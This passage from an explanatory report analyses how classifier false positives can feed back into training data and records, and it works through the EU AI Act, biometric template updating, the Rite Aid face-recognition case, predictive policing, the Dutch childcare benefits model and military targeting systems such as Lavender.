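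These results are also difficult to apply to a classifier that trains on stored records. In test-time adaptation, the errors are in the weights, so restoring the old weights removes them. In the 2022 intensive-care simulations, Adam and colleagues completely reset the weights by training the model from scratch at every update, but it still deteriorated because the errors were in the data. Triggers based on confidence may also fail, since a loop can make a classifier more confident while it gets worse.

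### Recording where each label came from

To repair the data, developers have to know which labels the faulty classifier could have influenced. This information is called provenance. It has to be stored when the label is created, because a wrong label looks the same as a correct one afterwards. A useful record would contain:

- who or what supplied the label, such as a doctor, a laboratory test, the classifier, or a rule that treats silence as agreement
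- which version of the classifier was running, with its score and threshold
- whether the reviewer saw the classifier's answer before judging the case
- whether anyone acted on the answer

Marking a label only as "confirmed by a human" isn't enough, because the reviewer may have copied the machine. Adam and colleagues propose questioning clinicians before and after a prediction, which would partly show whether this happened. They suggest leaving cases with unreliable predictions out of the next update.

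Suppose an organisation has 5,000 positives that were labelled by hand before launch. It then adds the 900 true and 999 false hits that its reviewers confirmed in the database example. If it recorded where each label came from, it can set aside the 1,899 new labels and recheck only those. Otherwise, it has to recheck all 6,899 or delete them all, including the correct ones.

Restoring an old version of the classifier, called a rollback, doesn't stop the loop on its own. If the developers in the seven-band example restore the first version after round 4, its false positive rate returns to 13%. But if they then retrain it on the records from round 4, the rate immediately returns to 41%. If they delete those records but still record every false positive as a positive, the rate reaches 41% again after two updates. A lasting repair therefore requires restoring an old version, cleaning the data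 and changing how new labels are produced.

The developers also have to recalculate the threshold from clean labels, because resetting it on corrupted records let the false positive rate rise in the 2020 study. They have to find other copies of the corrupted records too, because other classifiers may have trained on them and cleaning a training set doesn't correct the file of a patient or a suspect.

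The evidence for provenance comes mainly from a related problem in hospitals. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, used records from 130,000 patients to simulate models whose correct warnings prevent deaths, so that true positives look like false ones in the records. This is the opposite of an error feedback loop, but it raises the same question of which patients' records are still suitable for training.

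In one simulation, Vaid and colleagues assumed that 5% of correct warnings prevented a death and that up to 1% of the patients correctly predicted to survive died because they received too little attention. After retraining, the average false positive rate was 52%, compared with 40% without any influence from the model. They tried two remedies that depend on knowing whose treatment a prediction had changed. They either removed those patients from the data or added a feature with information about the earlier prediction. Neither remedy fixed the false positive rate. Models also tended to rely too heavily on the added feature, which made them perform worse on new patients.

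Another simulation showed why an organisation has to track all of its models together. One model warned of kidney injury, and the researchers trained a second model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the training data, 404 had followed a kidney injury. When half of the first model's correct warnings were effective, 185 of those patients survived instead. Even before anyone used the second model, its false positive rate was 46% instead of 37%. At this level of influence, the two remedies made no noticeable difference.

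Vaid and colleagues warn that every patient with a positive prediction may become unsuitable for training unless the hospital keeps accurate records of which predictions clinicians acted on. In their view, a hospital without a way to keep such records would have to stop using its models until it had one.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15(4) of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release or first use. Developers must design these systems to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. They must also address any such loops with suitable mitigation measures.

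One of the act's recitals, which explain its purpose, gives the reason for this obligation: bias can lead to unlawful discrimination, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations (feedback loops)", as quoted by artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. The obligation is broad, but it leaves the choice of remedy open and sets no limit on the false positive rate. It is also unclear how it applies to a classifier that stays fixed in use while its developer retrains it separately and ships a new version every year. Errors can feed back through such a classifier just as they can through one that updates itself.

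The obligation also depends on whether a system counts as high-risk. Under Article 6, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, that category covers certain safety components and regulated products, as well as the uses listed in Annex III, which include some in policing and welfare. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions, but not if it profiles people. A developer who claims that human reviewers make the decisions would therefore need evidence that those reviewers don't simply accept the system's output.

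These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

The act also requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release. Recital 155, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes this as a way to address risks from systems that continue to learn. But the requirement excludes sensitive operational data held by law enforcement authorities. For a police system, the excluded data could include the case outcomes a developer would need to check whether false positives had been recorded as positives.

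Under Article 2(3), the act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Article 15(4) therefore places no duty on the developer of a purely military classifier, even if the classifier retrains on its own false positives. If a police force used the same classifier for ordinary law enforcement, the exclusion would not cover that use.

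## What happens when false matches feed police, shop and welfare systems?

A false match can do lasting harm without reaching a training set. It may stay in a stored face template, on a shop's list of suspected thieves or in a family's benefits file, where it can cause further errors. Biometric systems, which recognise people by features such as a face or a fingerprint, are the simplest case, because some adapt their stored templates to everyone they accept.

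### Templates that change with every accepted sample

A biometric lock stores a template of its owner's features and opens for anyone whose new sample is close enough to that template. Bodies change and sensors are imprecise, so a fixed template slowly goes out of date. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes a remedy called template updating, in which the system adapts the template to further samples it collects from the user.

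If nobody confirms who the person was, the system's own decision serves as the label. When it accepts a stranger, it may add the stranger's features to the owner's stored template. According to *Hybrid Template Update System for Unimodal Biometric Systems* (2012), the template can then move further and further from the owner's real features, and the system accepts more impostors.

Suppose the template is the average of the last five accepted samples, the owner's samples average 0 on some scale, and the system accepts anyone within 3 units of the template. At first the system accepts a stranger whose face is at 2.9 but rejects another at 3.4. The first stranger's sample replaces one of the five and moves the template to 0.58. The second stranger is now 2.82 units away, so the system accepts them too.

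If the stranger at 2.9 opens the lock three times in a row, the template reaches 1.74. The owner's samples vary, and one at −1.5 would now be 3.24 units away, so the system would reject it and not use it to move the template back. But if the owner opens the lock five times after a single false acceptance, the stranger's sample drops out of the average and the template returns to 0. So the danger is greatest when the owner rarely uses the system.

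This is an error feedback loop in the full sense, and without a further check the propagation probability p is 1.

Setting a stricter threshold for updating the template than for granting access offers some protection. With an update limit of 1.5 units, the stranger at 2.9 would still open the lock but wouldn't change the template. However, the system would also ignore the owner's most unusual samples, which may be the ones it needs. Security software that learns only from its most confident labels has the same drawback. A strict limit also doesn't rule out deliberate abuse. *Biometric Backdoors* demonstrates an attack through the update procedure and a method for detecting it.

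The 2012 paper on hybrid updating instead keeps several templates for each user, updates them by different methods and combines their results. It reports better performance than ordinary self-updating. The method presumably helps as long as the templates aren't all updated with the same stranger's data.

### A bad watchlist and an unchanged matcher

Between 2012 and 2020, the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for known thieves in its shops. According to *More Than a Ban on Facial Recognition Use* (2023), a summary of the case by the law firm Mayer Brown, cameras took live images of shoppers and software compared them with everyone in an enrolment database. When the software found a match, it sent employees an alert with instructions for handling the suspected shoplifter.

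In 2023 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, accused Rite Aid of failing to prevent the use of low-quality images, train its staff adequately and monitor accuracy after launch. The company had no enforced procedure for tracking how many matches were false or what employees did because of them. It later switched to software with a button for reporting a "bad match" and required employees to use it, but the FTC alleges that monitoring remained inadequate.

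Rite Aid settled the case, but ABC7's *Rite Aid banned from use of facial recognition in stores* quotes the company as saying that it "fundamentally" disagreed with the allegations about face recognition. The details below are therefore the agency's claims, which no court tested at trial.

One bad photo on the list can cause many false alerts. According to FTC guidance for other businesses, a vendor had warned Rite Aid that an enrolment without a good photo was not useful. The company set quality standards but regularly broke them by using blurry pictures taken in poor light.

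Suppose a list has 1,000 good photos, the software wrongly matches one comparison in 100,000, and a shop has 500 visitors a day. The software compares each visitor with all 1,000 photos, so the shop gets about five false alerts a day. Adding a single blurry photo that wrongly matches one visitor in 1,000 produces another false alert every two days, as many as 100 good photos would.

The reported alerts were also concentrated. Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* reports that in one period the system generated over 1,000 alerts for the same person, nearly 5% of the total. That implies more than 20,000 alerts overall. Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition* adds that the system flagged the same person at dozens of stores across the country, and sometimes matched customers with people whom employees had enrolled thousands of miles away. Someone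 reviewing the alerts together could have spotted such patterns without knowing whether any particular match was correct.

Employees acted on the alerts one at a time. In one case that Manatt recounts, an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. In another, employees called the police about a Black woman and asked her to leave, although they had described the person in the enrolment photo as "a white lady with blonde hair". They noticed the mistake only afterwards. A person who has already seen the system's answer can miss even an error that is obvious from the photo. Fox Business also reports that false positives were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian communities.

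These accounts describe a poor list and unchecked alerts, but they don't establish that anybody retrained the matcher on its own false matches. Even if the matcher never changes, though, its false matches can make the list grow. Suppose staff in the invented shop added every wrongly stopped customer to the list. With five false alerts a day, the list of 1,000 would grow by 0.5% a day. Both the list and the number of daily false alerts would double in less than five months. If staff added only one in ten of these customers, doubling would take almost four years.

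An error of this kind would also be hard to find by testing the software. The next time a wrongly listed customer came in, the matcher would recognise the face correctly. The mistake would be the entry listing the customer as a thief, which a test of matching accuracy wouldn't check.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for five years. According to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, the company also had to delete the images it had collected and any algorithms it had developed with them, the two places where an error could survive.

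A false match in a police search can contaminate the records used in later searches. Suppose officers compare a picture from a security camera with a database of arrest photos, arrest the wrong person and photograph them. The new photo carries the right name, so training on it doesn't make the matcher confuse two faces. But it adds the person to the database, or adds another picture if they were already there, which gives later searches another chance to return them. If the police also count the arrest as a successful match, the error makes their statistics look better.

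False matches can make the matcher itself worse if the police send back "confirmed" pairs of photos and the developer trains on them. A falsely matched pair then trains the next version to treat two different people as the same person. If the developer uses other training data and never sees police cases, the damage is limited to the records. To keep false matches out of the training data, the developer needs to know whether something other than the match, such as fingerprints, confirmed the identity.

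### Patrols that produce their own evidence

Predictive policing software uses records of past incidents to decide where to send patrols. Residents report some of these incidents, and officers discover others on patrol. Officers can discover crimes only in the areas where they are sent.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this feedback with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the area it stands for and put the ball back. If they discover a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour, which makes that area more likely to get the next patrol.

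The aim is to give each area a share of patrols equal to its share of crime. If both areas have the same crime rate, each should get half. But in the urn, the long-term split is random and depends on the starting balls. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, area A's eventual share has a 95% chance of falling between about 29% and 71%. The police would mistake an uneven split for a difference in crime.

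In Ensign and colleagues' urn model of patrol allocation, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol, however small the difference in crime rates. If a visit has a 10% chance of finding a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B, the model settles on area B with probability one, although a fair division would give B only 52% of patrols.

That result describes the very long run, and a difference this small takes a long time to have much effect. If the police start with 100 records from each area, a rough calculation that ignores chance gives area B about 56% of the patrols after some 2,000 new incidents. At one patrol a day, that would take more than 50 years. The process is faster when the crime rates differ more, or when the system discards old records so that each new one counts for more. For a related reason, a sliding window of training data made the feedback loop worse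 in the intensive-care simulations.

Ensign and colleagues then used figures for Oakland, California, from a 2016 simulation by Lum and Isaac. Lum and Isaac had used public health data to estimate where drug use occurs and compared the result with police records. Ensign and colleagues paired the area that had the most recorded incidents with each of two others in turn, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each round.

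| | Busiest area and second-busiest | Busiest area and a randomly chosen one |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded incidents at the start | 609 and 379 | 609 and 7 |
| Estimated drug-use incidents per day | 3.69 and 2.82 | 3.69 and 2.36 |
| Busiest area's fair share of patrols | 56.7% | 61.0% |
| Its share if only discovered incidents count | 100% | 100% |
| Its share if reported incidents count equally | about 60% | about 66% |

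In the second pair, the busiest area had 87 times as many recorded incidents as the randomly chosen one but only about 1.6 times as much estimated drug use, which shows how misleading the records can be.

The shares in the last row come from Ensign and colleagues' formula for a mix of reported and discovered incidents. Residents' reports limit the error much as a steady supply of human labels limits drift in a classifier. But the formula assumes that people report crime at its true rate wherever they live, and that patrols don't affect how much they report. Ensign and colleagues suspect that these assumptions make their result look better than it should.

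Lum and Isaac had tested PredPol, a program that police in Los Angeles and other US cities used. It treats crimes like earthquakes that cause aftershocks. For area r at time t, the predicted rate is

λᵣ(t) = μᵣ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)),

where μᵣ is the area's background rate and the sum runs over its past incidents, which happened at times tᵢ. Each incident adds a boost that fades at speed ω, and θ is the number of further incidents it leads the program to expect. Incident records are the only input, so the program predicts where the police will record incidents, which may not be where most crime happens. In Lum and Isaac's simulation of Oakland, it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods, and its predictions moved far from the estimated true rates.

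Ensign and colleagues propose filtering the incident records that go into the program and leaving the program itself unchanged. The filter keeps each record with a probability equal to the share of patrols that went to the other area. Suppose the police send 900 of 1,000 patrols to area A, where the crime rate is 10%, and 100 to area B, where it is 11%. Officers record about 90 incidents in area A and 11 in area B. On average, the filter keeps 10% of the records from area A and 90% of those from area B. That leaves about 9 records from area A and 9.9 from area B, which matches the true ratio of 10 to 11.

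It also discards more than 80 of the 101 records. The police could instead keep them all and give less weight to those from heavily patrolled areas, as auditors do with groups they have sampled more often. Neither method can correct for an area that is never patrolled, because it produces no records.

The researchers tested the filter on PredPol in 300 simulated one-year runs, retraining the program every day on the previous 180 days of data. Without the filter, its predictions varied wildly from run to run and didn't settle at the right values. With the filter, they still fluctuated, but around the right values.

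This feedback loop can occur without any false positives. Even if every recorded drug offence happened, the records omit the offences that no officer saw. Checking the records one by one wouldn't reveal this error, which appears only when the police compare areas. If officers also arrest innocent people, wrong labels add to the problem, and the filter doesn't remove them.

The evidence for the loop comes from theory and simulation. The Oakland experiments used real police records and a model that police forces used, but simulated the new crimes and patrols. They show how such a system can affect its own data, but not how much it shifted patrols in any city.

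### What "self-learning" meant in the Dutch benefits office

The Dutch childcare benefits model did retrain on cases it had selected. The Netherlands refunds part of parents' childcare costs, and in 2013 the tax authority's benefits office began using a risk classification model to find applications that might contain mistakes. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) made the model one of the best-known examples of a harmful algorithm. In response, the Dutch finance ministry sent parliament a detailed account of how the model had worked (Ministerie van Financiën, 2021).

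Once a month, the model gave every pending new or changed application a score between 0 and 1, based on indicators such as income, number of children and the distance between home and daycare. Over 90% of applications scored below 0.2. Employees manually reviewed as many of the highest-scoring applications as they had time for. They could not see the score or the reason for the selection, which should have made them less likely to copy the model's judgement. But if they knew that a selected application was probably risky, they may still have expected to find something wrong.

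Amnesty defines a self-learning algorithm as one that changes how it works without a human programming the changes. The official accounts describe something closer to ordinary retraining. Employees built the first version from applications that the office had reviewed by hand and found correct or incorrect. Over the following years, they added applications that the model had selected and employees had then reviewed, as well as some that they had picked at random. Each training round changed the weights of the indicators and sometimes removed one.

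The country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, obtained eight of the resulting scorecards, dated from March 2016 to April 2019. Its July 2020 report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, describes them. The office hadn't documented earlier training rounds, so nobody can tell from the scorecards how the model changed in its first three years.

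### Which mistakes could have returned to the model

When reviewers suspected a mistake, they asked the family for documents. In its letter, the ministry admits that the office wrongly reduced benefits when families didn't send these documents or when the office failed to record them properly. Since the office also used reviewed applications as training examples, the model was probably trained on some correct applications labelled as incorrect. This is an inference, because the letter contains no individual case traced from a lost document to a training label.

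If it happened, p was the share of selected, correctly completed applications that the office recorded as incorrect. Suppose 40 of 100 selected applications were correct and 10 of those 40 families lost their benefit because of a missing document. Then p would be 0.25. In the seven-band example, errors persisted without spreading when p was 0.25, but spread when it was 0.5. The random cases would have made the training data more representative, but if they went through the same procedure, missing documents could have made their labels wrong too.

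There is good evidence that p was below 1, because retraining reduced an unfair weight. One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and not having it raised the score. According to Ministerie van Financiën, the indicator lost influence over the years because the model received more and more examples of correct applications from people without Dutch citizenship. In October 2018 the office removed it from the childcare model because it no longer helped predictions. This decline would have been much less likely if every selected application had returned as incorrect.

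It took more than five years, though, and the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, judged the use of the indicator unlawful and discriminatory. Other features could still single out many of the same families. Among the 1,000 highest childcare scores that officials later examined, people without Dutch citizenship, single parents and families with an income below €20,000 were overrepresented. The ministry attributes part of this to poorer families receiving larger benefits, but it couldn't rule out bias in the model.

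A wrong decision could also have raised a family's score without any retraining. The indicators included debts to the benefits office. If the office wrongly demanded money back, the family had a new debt, and if debts raised the score, the model became more likely to select the family's next change. Pagan and colleagues call this a feature feedback loop, because the decision changes what the system observes about a person rather than what the person is like. Their example is a credit score that changes after a loan decision.

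The office trained the model to find incorrect applications, and a missing signature could make an application incorrect. But according to Amnesty, reviewers could label a parent a fraudster however minor the mistake was. Parents with this label who had to repay more than €3,000 automatically received a second label, for deliberate intent or gross negligence, and lost the right to pay in instalments. In these cases, the training label may have been correct while the accusation in the family's file was false.

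Amnesty and the ministry disagree about what first happened to families who were selected. Amnesty writes that the office suspended their benefit. According to the ministry, new applicants waited up to several months, while existing recipients kept their old benefit and waited only for any increase they had requested. Both agree that the later consequences could be severe. Parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. By June 2021, 42,000 parents and caregivers had come forward as victims.

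Strict laws and human suspicion caused much of this harm, and Amnesty doesn't blame the model for all of it. For example, after a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, officials themselves extended the suspicion to all 6,047 applicants with that nationality and investigated them.

### How the model came to light

The model selected applications from April 2013 to November 2019. The office then stopped using it because the reviewers were needed to deal with a growing backlog of objections and complaints. It shut the model down permanently in July 2020 because the model didn't comply with data protection law. No monitoring system had raised an alarm about false positives. The office had evaluated how the model worked technically and what it yielded, but the ministry concedes that nobody had looked closely enough at its purpose and its results as a whole.

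Families could hardly expose it either. They didn't know that an algorithm had selected them, and the tax authority refused to explain what was wrong with their applications. The first clues came from organisations that dealt with many families. A childminding agency in Eindhoven discovered in 2016, according to Nextens, that the tax authority kept parents' second nationality in a spreadsheet. A daycare centre in Almere complained after half of its parents, nearly all of them with a foreign background, had lost their benefit.

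The data protection authority received a tip in April 2017 and a similar one in July. When it asked the tax authority about them, the tax authority said that nationality played no role in selecting people for extra checks. In April 2019 the director of the benefits office withdrew that statement as incorrect or incomplete. Investigators visited the office the same month, questioned employees and demanded documents, including the scorecards.

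The citizenship indicator was visible in the scorecards because it had its own line. Wrong training labels affect the weights but aren't listed there, so only an independent audit of the reviewed applications could find them.

Governments still use risk profiling. Amnesty International (2026) lists the Dutch system with others used for benefit fraud investigations in Denmark and residence permits in France. In 2021 it called for a ban on self-learning algorithms in public decisions that have legal effects or a major impact on people. Such a ban would prevent a model from retraining on its own false positives while in use. In the Dutch case, it would also have kept the citizenship indicator at its original weight, although Amnesty wanted a separate ban on using nationality in risk scores. Neither ban would have led the office to find the missing documents or correct a debt it had created by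 mistake.

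## Could this happen in military targeting, and has it?

Dutch investigators could demand the benefits office's scorecards. Few outsiders have that kind of access to a military targeting system, and the people it wrongly selects may not survive to complain. An error feedback loop could therefore run for a long time before anyone noticed. For such a loop to exist, four conditions would have to hold:

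1. Some labels in the training data are wrong, so the classifier takes certain civilians for fighters.
2. The people who review its output approve most of these false positives.
3. The records of an attack list the target as an enemy unless somebody proves otherwise.
4. Developers retrain the classifier on those records.

The loop can start without wrong labels, because a classifier trained on correct data still makes false positives, but wrong labels give it more errors to feed back. Review and record-keeping together determine the propagation probability p. If reviewers approve 80% of the false positives and the records list 90% of those as enemies, p is 0.72, more than enough for errors to spread in the seven-band example. But if nobody retrains the classifier, a high p doesn't make it any worse, even if its errors kill many people.

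### Who counted as a Hamas operative

Lavender is a program that Israeli intelligence used to find suspected militants in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) describes it from interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who served in the war. *‘The machine did it coldly’* (McKernan and Davies, 2024) covered the story for a British newspaper, but +972 had shared its accounts with that newspaper (Fortune, 2024), so the two reports don't independently confirm each other.

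According to the officers, Lavender learned from known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It looked for features these people had in common, then gave almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone whose rating reached the threshold became a potential target.

A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine. The book's examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. In peacetime, the last two may be useful evidence. During a bombing campaign, civilians lose their phones, lend them to relatives and flee from one address to another, so more of them would look suspicious. This concept drift could cause false positives even if every training label were correct.

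A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told +972 Magazine that some of the labels were wrong. The team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, he said, and applied it to employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. He thought this made Lavender more likely to select civilians when the army applied it to the whole population.

His reasoning is plausible, because wrong labels do more harm when the mislabelled people resemble one another. Civil defence workers call the same stations and colleagues, so a classifier can learn their pattern and give high ratings to other civil defence workers who weren't in the training data.

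This is the most direct public claim about wrong training labels in a military targeting system, but it comes from a single anonymous source. The wrong labels he describes came from people who used too broad a definition of the class Lavender was meant to find, not from Lavender's earlier output. They could have started an error feedback loop, but they don't show that there was one.

The officers mention other false positives that better training labels wouldn't have prevented. Lavender sometimes marked residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative, or who used a phone that had once belonged to one. In those cases the program may have correctly recognised a militant's data but linked it to the wrong person.

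The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes its reply that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources. If so, Lavender has no training labels that could be wrong. However, +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to lists of known militants, ranks them and applies a threshold. Such a system is a classifier, though he may not have been talking about Lavender. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

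A classifier of this kind may have very few known examples to learn from. SKYNET, an older US National Security Agency program, searched mobile phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. According to slides that became public in 2015, it had the records of about 55 million phone users in Pakistan but only seven known couriers. One wrong label among those seven would have made a seventh of its courier examples false.

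The slides give a false positive rate of 0.008% at a threshold that missed half of the couriers. Among 55 million phone users, that rate would flag 4,400 people by mistake. If there were 100 couriers among the users, the program would have found about 50 of them, and 99% of the people it flagged would have been innocent. One of the highest scores belonged to an Al Jazeera journalist whose work included interviewing militants. The slides don't show that a score alone ever led to a strike, or that the agency retrained the program on the people it had flagged.

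### What an accuracy of 90% means

About two weeks into the war, according to +972 Magazine, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected. They concluded that it had correctly identified a link to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the reasons for each selection.

The officers call this figure accuracy, but it is precision, because the sample contained only people whom Lavender had marked. At its peak, they say, Lavender marked about 37,000 people, so if 10% were errors, about 3,700 of them didn't belong to a military wing. Even with that many errors, if 40,000 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were militants, the false positive rate would be only about 0.16%, which is good for a classifier by the usual standards.

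These figures count people marked rather than killed. Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked, and the IDF denies that a list of people to kill existed. But one wrong mark could also lead to the deaths of people who were not marked. The officers say that the army usually struck marked men at home, at night, with their families present. Two of them say that the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilians to be killed for each junior operative.

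A sample of several hundred can give a reasonable estimate of precision, but only for the threshold, the date and the definition of an operative that the checkers used. The first two rows of this table follow from the reported figures, assuming a sample of 300. The other two use invented figures to show how far the true number could differ.

| | Share of marks that are wrong | Wrongly marked people out of 37,000 |
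|---|---|---|
| The sample's result | 10% | 3,700 |
| Range allowed by chance in a sample of 300 | 7% to 14% | 2,600 to 5,200 |
| Lower threshold after the sample | 18% | 6,700 |
| Civil defence workers counted as operatives | 25% | 9,250 |

In the third row, the sample came from a list of 27,000 people, 10% of whom were wrongly listed. Officers then lowered the threshold and added 10,000 people on weaker evidence, 40% of them wrongly. Something like this may have happened. A senior officer whom +972 Magazine calls B. says that the number of marked people changed all the time, and that the army attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets. He says the definition of an operative was at times so broad that the machine produced "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers".

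In the last row, the checkers found 30 clear errors among 300 people but counted 45 civil defence workers as correctly classified, because they used the same broad definition as the training data. The measured error rate is therefore 10%, while the true rate is 25%. Checking a larger sample would narrow the margin of error around the 10% figure but would not bring it closer to 25%.

The check also wasn't an independent audit. Lavender had selected everyone in the sample, so the checkers already knew it had marked each person. That could have made them more inclined to agree, as in the experiments with radiologists. And because they looked only at marked people, they couldn't tell how many militants Lavender missed.

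Even so, the army drew a random sample, checked it by hand and got a usable number, which is more than Rite Aid or the Dutch benefits office seems to have done. The more serious problem is that it reportedly took a precision of 90% as a reason to stop looking for errors, when it should have looked for the 10% of flags that were wrong.

### Twenty seconds per person

The officers say only one check remained before the army bombed the home of a suspected junior militant. Someone made sure the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because the military wings have no women in their ranks. B. says he spent 20 seconds on each target and "had zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

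This check can remove only the women whom Lavender marked by mistake. If a fifth of the 3,700 false positives were women, it would remove 740 women and leave 2,960 men. If a militant had given his phone to his son or brother, the reviewer would hear a male voice and approve the target.

Reviewing all 37,000 people would take about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each. A hundred analysts working eight hours a day could finish the longer review in about 23 days, so a proper review would have been slow but possible. One officer who defended the practice said that an intelligence officer's time was worth spending on a senior commander but not on a junior militant, and that in war one has to accept the errors.

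The IDF's description is very different. It told +972 Magazine that AI tools only assist officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that every target is legitimate under IDF directives and international law. If analysts did this properly, p would have been low.

The two accounts disagree about both what the rules required and what people did. The officers say nobody required them to check the evidence independently. Their account mainly covers the first weeks of the war, so the practice may have changed later. Without review logs showing how long analysts spent and how many targets they rejected, outsiders can't tell how many false positives got through.

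### How militaries record the dead

*The Drone Papers*, a set of leaked US military documents published in 2015, are the best public evidence of how unidentified victims of air strikes are recorded. They cover Operation Haymaker, a special forces campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan. Between January 2012 and February 2013, its air strikes killed more than 200 people, of whom only 35 were the intended targets.

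The documents label people killed in strikes as EKIA, "enemy killed in action", even if they weren't the intended targets. The person who leaked the documents said men kept this label unless evidence emerged after their deaths that they had not been fighters. Some of the roughly 165 other people were probably fighters, since militants travel and meet with one another. The records can't show how many, because they use the same label for known fighters and for unknown men killed near them.

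Article 50 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions makes the opposite assumption, that a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. Neither the United States nor Israel is a party to the Protocol. The article protects people from attack but doesn't govern how a military fills in its records afterwards. If those records later become training data, the default matters a great deal, because it sets the labels for people whose status was in doubt.

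Suppose a strike kills five fighters and five civilians. Investigators identify three of the fighters and two of the civilians, and know nothing about the other five people.

| Treatment of the unidentified dead | Recorded as enemies | Of these, wrong | Recorded as civilians | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enemy by default | 8 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Civilian by default | 3 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Unknown, and left out of training | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

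With "enemy" as the default, three of the five civilians are recorded as enemies, so p is 0.6. With "civilian" as the default, p is zero, but two fighters have the wrong label. The last row gives the cleanest labels for training a classifier because nobody has to guess. However, it leaves fewer examples, and the people investigators can identify may not be typical of the rest.

The EKIA figures are more than a decade old and come from one campaign. They document a rule for counting the dead, and there is no sign that anyone used those counts to train a classifier. No comparable document about Lavender's targets has become public, but +972 Magazine reports that the army sometimes bombed a home when the marked person wasn't there, because officers hadn't checked in real time. If the army recorded such a strike only as an attack on the target, the record contains no evidence about who the target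 was.

More recent US records seem unlikely to help correct many errors either. The Intercept (2026) reports that the Pentagon abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm in 2025. In May 2026 the head of Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from 13,629 munitions. That doesn't show whether the other munitions hit valid targets or civilians. A developer who treated the lack of an investigation as confirmation that a target was valid would make the same mistake as an email service that treats an unopened spam folder as agreement with its filter.

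### Has anyone retrained a classifier on strike records?

The public reporting on Lavender, SKYNET and the American Project Maven contains no case in which developers took people or objects that a targeting system had wrongly flagged, recorded them as confirmed enemies and trained the next version on them. So there is evidence for parts of an error feedback loop, but not for the whole loop.

The lack of evidence is weak reassurance, because militaries rarely publish how they train their models. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by a British defence think tank, finds no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use. The model may have stayed fixed, in which case its false positives couldn't make it worse, or the army may have updated it without correcting the errors. The Unit 8200 commander's book says that such a machine will come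 to identify new features on its own, which implies some kind of further learning, but the passage doesn't specify which labels the machine would learn from.

Lavender could have repeated its own errors without retraining, in the way that a wrongly demanded repayment may have raised a Dutch family's risk score. If contact with a known militant raises a person's rating, wrongly adding someone to the list of known militants raises the ratings of their relatives, colleagues and friends. Some of them may then reach the threshold too. Suppose each wrongly marked person leads to R further false marks on average. When R is below 1, every original error produces

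1 / (1 − R)

errors in total. With R = 0.3 that is about 1.4, and with R = 0.9 it is 10. When R is 1 or more, the errors can keep spreading until few similar people are left. This requires the army to have treated people marked by Lavender as known militants when it calculated other people's ratings, and nobody has shown that it did.

Project Maven, a US military program, applies computer vision to drone video, satellite images and radar data to find objects such as vehicles. An analyst can often check its labels by looking at the picture again. If the program mistook a rock for a truck, the analyst can see the error, and developers can return the image to the training data as a negative example. They can't check whether someone belongs to an armed group by looking at the picture again.

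A strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019 shows where such a check stops working. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that the program detected a vehicle that human observers had missed during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The ground commander then called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat said that he and two friends were on their way home from work at an olive press. His friends died and he lost an arm.

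If Barakat is right, the label "vehicle" was correct but "threat" was wrong. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Training a vehicle detector on that footage would do no harm, but a program trained on it to recognise hostile vehicles could learn to classify a car driving past a raid as hostile.

### Strikes that nobody can trace back to a model

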